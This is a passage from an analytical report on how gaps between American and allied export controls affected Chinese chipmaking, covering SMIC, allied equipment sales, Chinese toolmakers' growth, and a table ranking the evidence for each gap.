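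Counting generations is a rough method. SMIC had only just begun making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, so the early figure compares a first product with other companies' mature ones. Comparing density and efficiency gives a similar result, however. SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its latest processors. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of the phone processor found progress on density but a large shortfall in efficiency. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

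The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines probably explains most of this. Washington and The Hague have agreed on that restriction since 2019, so it has no gap. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is similar, because American law applies to all the foreign makers. When Huawei could no longer buy enough HBM, it gave the Ascend 950PR a substitute with half the bandwidth of the memory in the older 910C. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM alone. In the controls' two clearest successes, allied companies could not sell what American rules restricted.

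Evidence on the Entity List is less specific to chips. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared Chinese companies on the list with similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. The researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They found that being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but did not usually threaten a company's survival. Their data cannot show whether listed companies moved business to new affiliates, as Huawei and SMIC appear to have done, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to affiliates.

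SMIC has grown since the United States added it to the Entity List in 2020, partly because of other American controls. Restrictions on AI chips pushed Chinese customers towards SMIC, the only local supplier of 7-nanometre logic, and it could meet some of that demand because it could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines.

### What China bought from the allies

The House Select Committee's sales data showed that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted customers, but not why. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to isolate the effect of the American controls. They studied monthly exports of 32 types of chip-related product from January 2017 to August 2024, comparing controlled products going to China with the same products going elsewhere and with uncontrolled products going to China.

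After the American controls took effect, equipment exports to China from six other economies rose by 66% on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. Exports from the EU rose 139%, from Singapore 94% and from Japan 65%, while Taiwan's fell 38%. This is the strongest statistical evidence that Chinese buyers turned to allied suppliers, but several features of the data make it weaker evidence about advanced chips.

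- American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so allied companies were not simply taking over lost American sales.
- The increase was 28% after the October 2022 rules and 74% after those of November 2023. By then Chinese buyers also feared new Dutch and Japanese restrictions, so some of the purchases were probably stockpiling.
- China was subsidising its chip industry throughout the period. When the economists allowed for changes in demand across broader groups of products, the average increase fell from 66% to about 37%, though it remained statistically significant.
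- Customs categories do not show whether a machine went to a 7-nanometre plant or a 28-nanometre one.

The last of these problems is serious because China was building many plants for older chips. According to McGuire, almost 60% of such plants that began production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production after the controls. The share rose sharply during 2023, which they attribute to plants that China had planned for years. Their production data do not separate advanced chips from older ones.

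Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the study of allied legal powers, examined toolmakers' accounts in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS paper from late 2024. Every year from 2016 to 2024, the combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster in China than elsewhere. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment, also did better in China than elsewhere. The pattern began before the controls and continued after they took effect.

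Allen thought the most likely explanation was that Chinese plants were buying early, before the next round of restrictions. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. Sales in 2023 and 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to production in those years and a better guide to what Chinese plants will be able to make later.

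Allen also found that American toolmakers were shipping more of their machines from abroad. In 2016 their sales in China were about equal to American exports of chipmaking tools to China, but by 2024 their sales were three times as large. KLA and Applied Materials have plants in Singapore, and Lam's largest is in Malaysia. Some of the increase that Bonnet and colleagues found in Singapore's exports therefore probably came from American companies. This also helps explain why American export figures are a poor measure of what American companies lost.

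Allen concluded that the controls affected the type of machines China bought more than the number. Chinese plants bought fewer advanced machines and more older ones, while demand for advanced machines moved to other countries.

### Chinese substitutes

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reported. Rhodium Group found that the combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers for the main production steps grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before December 2024, and concluded that American controls had accelerated China's campaign for self-reliance. A second CSIS study, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, likewise argues that the controls are "inadvertently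 catalyzing" a more urgent push for autonomy.

The best causal evidence for this view comes from an older American rule. In 2007 the United States required licences for certain goods with possible military uses in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported these goods with companies that had imported 18 kinds of product that American officials removed from the draft list. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers' applications for patents related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

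Patent applications do not show that a company can build a working machine, and the goods restricted in 2007 were mostly easier to make than advanced lithography or etching equipment. The affected companies' total imports of those goods fell by 55% after 2007, so other countries did not replace the American supply. After 2022, by contrast, Dutch and Japanese companies sold to Chinese plants, which gave those plants less reason to try Chinese machines. The gaps may therefore have slowed the switch to Chinese lithography, deposition and etching tools. Allen similarly suggests that stockpiles of foreign tools temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

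China was also trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for 2025 that included supplying 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes and making immersion lithography machines at home. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main American rules. Yangtze Memory began a campaign to remove American technology from its plants in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, before any significant American controls applied to the company.

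Yangtze Memory's campaign nevertheless supports part of the argument that controls encourage substitution. The company acted because it feared American controls after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen accepts that this episode made Chinese leaders and companies much more determined to replace foreign suppliers, but he says building good machines also takes skills, parts and foreign help.

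Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015, but growth slowed after 2021, just as the controls became stricter, so the timing does not show a simple effect either. Growth may have slowed because the companies had lost American parts and expertise, or because their customers were busy buying foreign machines. Allen considers both explanations plausible and says that the data cannot establish which is right. He also notes that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls on that equipment.

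China may keep replacing foreign tools with its own whatever governments do. Ma reported that industry observers told *Global Times* this shift had become irreversible, whether the United States tightened or relaxed its rules. A state newspaper would be expected to print that, but Allen reached much the same conclusion about China's intentions. If both are right, closing the gaps would do little to change how much China wants its own tools, but it could affect how quickly Chinese toolmakers succeed, especially if it cut off their foreign parts.

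### If the allies had matched the American rules

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had adopted every American restriction in October 2022. SMIC would still have had its existing machines and its 7-nanometre process. It would probably also have kept its American machines running for a while without official support, as it actually did.

Without the gaps, the clearest difference would have been that China had fewer machines. Its stock of immersion machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023. The Center for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Huawei's 2026 target needs only a small part of that stock, so Huawei could probably have made its logic dies with the machines China already had in 2023. SMIC could not have planned to expand its advanced output several-fold with those machines unless it took some from its older lines.

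If allies had fully matched the American rules, they would also have copied the rules' weaknesses, such as Washington's delays in restricting new plants. McGuire describes plants whose operators call them 28-nanometre projects while working on finer processes. The American rules also leave out some useful tools. Epoch AI lists several kinds of chip-stacking machine that exporters can send to China without restriction, including bonding machines from the Dutch company Besi.

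Over the next few years, gaps in tool controls may matter most for AI chips in memory production, because memory is what limits Huawei now. CXMT had capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and could have capacity for 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. According to Epoch AI's survey of chip-stacking tools, export controls cover Lam's machines for etching the holes that connect the layers but not Tokyo Electron's. Epoch AI does not report how many of these machines CXMT has bought.

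The gaps probably did little to help China develop its 7-nanometre process but helped it considerably to expand production. They have not enabled China to make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres on a large scale. The available figures don't support a more exact estimate, such as the percentage of SMIC's output that depends on the gaps.

### Which gaps matter, by strength of evidence

The ranking below concerns how good the evidence is. A gap with little evidence could still turn out to be important.

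| Gap | Best evidence that it raised Chinese output | Main weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Higher allied exports after the American controls; counts of lithography machines in Chinese plants | Does not separate advanced plants from older ones, or current use from stockpiling | Strong for purchases, moderate for advanced chips |
| Servicing | Allied staff at advanced plants; the effect of small errors on yield | No measured comparison of yields with and without allied servicing | Moderate |
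| Components | Japanese suppliers can sell the kinds of parts that American companies may not | No figures for sales of parts to Chinese toolmakers | Weak |
| Persons | None | No count of the allied citizens involved, and no measure of what they contributed | None |

Servicing ranks above components because how it helps is well understood and allied companies are known to be doing it. According to McGuire, it has helped SMIC's most advanced plant keep operating, expand and improve its yields, though he gives no figures. CSIS's industry sources said that before October 2022 toolmakers helped advanced Chinese plants with work ranging from planning the building to troubleshooting, and sometimes did contract research on new processes. Customers could therefore gain a lot besides repairs.

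Experts disagree about how badly Chinese plants would suffer without Dutch and Japanese servicing. ChinaTalk points out that Tokyo Electron, like ASML, hires field engineers in China, and that subcontractors do some of the work. Chinese companies could also supply some replacement parts. Beijing RSLaser, for example, might supply replacement light sources for lithography machines, and unauthorised suppliers already copy parts for many tools. SMIC's survival without American servicing is only partial evidence that Chinese plants could cope, because Dutch and Japanese companies were still maintaining their own machines there.

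McGuire believes that Chinese toolmakers' ability to switch to Japanese parts has significantly blunted the American controls on components. He writes that the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of major subsystems, and that toolmakers often design a machine to accept parts from several competing companies. A Chinese toolmaker that loses an American pump or power supply can therefore often buy a Japanese one instead. The American controls might have had a limited effect anyway, because, according to Rhodium Group, Chinese toolmakers had already spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their reliance on American suppliers.

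There is no evidence that the gap in rules on persons has affected Chinese chip production. The closest evidence comes from industry sources, who told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove all American citizens from their supply chains. This suggests that Chinese buyers took the American rule seriously and expected suppliers to manage without Americans, but it does not show that production suffered or that Europeans or Japanese took over the Americans' work.

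The best-known cases of individuals helping China do not show how much the gap in rules on citizens has helped Chinese chip production. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen worked on a prototype that has made no chips. The former Samsung employees at CXMT probably did help a Chinese plant, but South Korean law already prohibited the conduct they were convicted of. The gap covers only allied citizens on Chinese payrolls who repair foreign machines or approve their purchase without breaking any law at home. Nobody has published a count of these people or compared plants that employ them with plants that do not.
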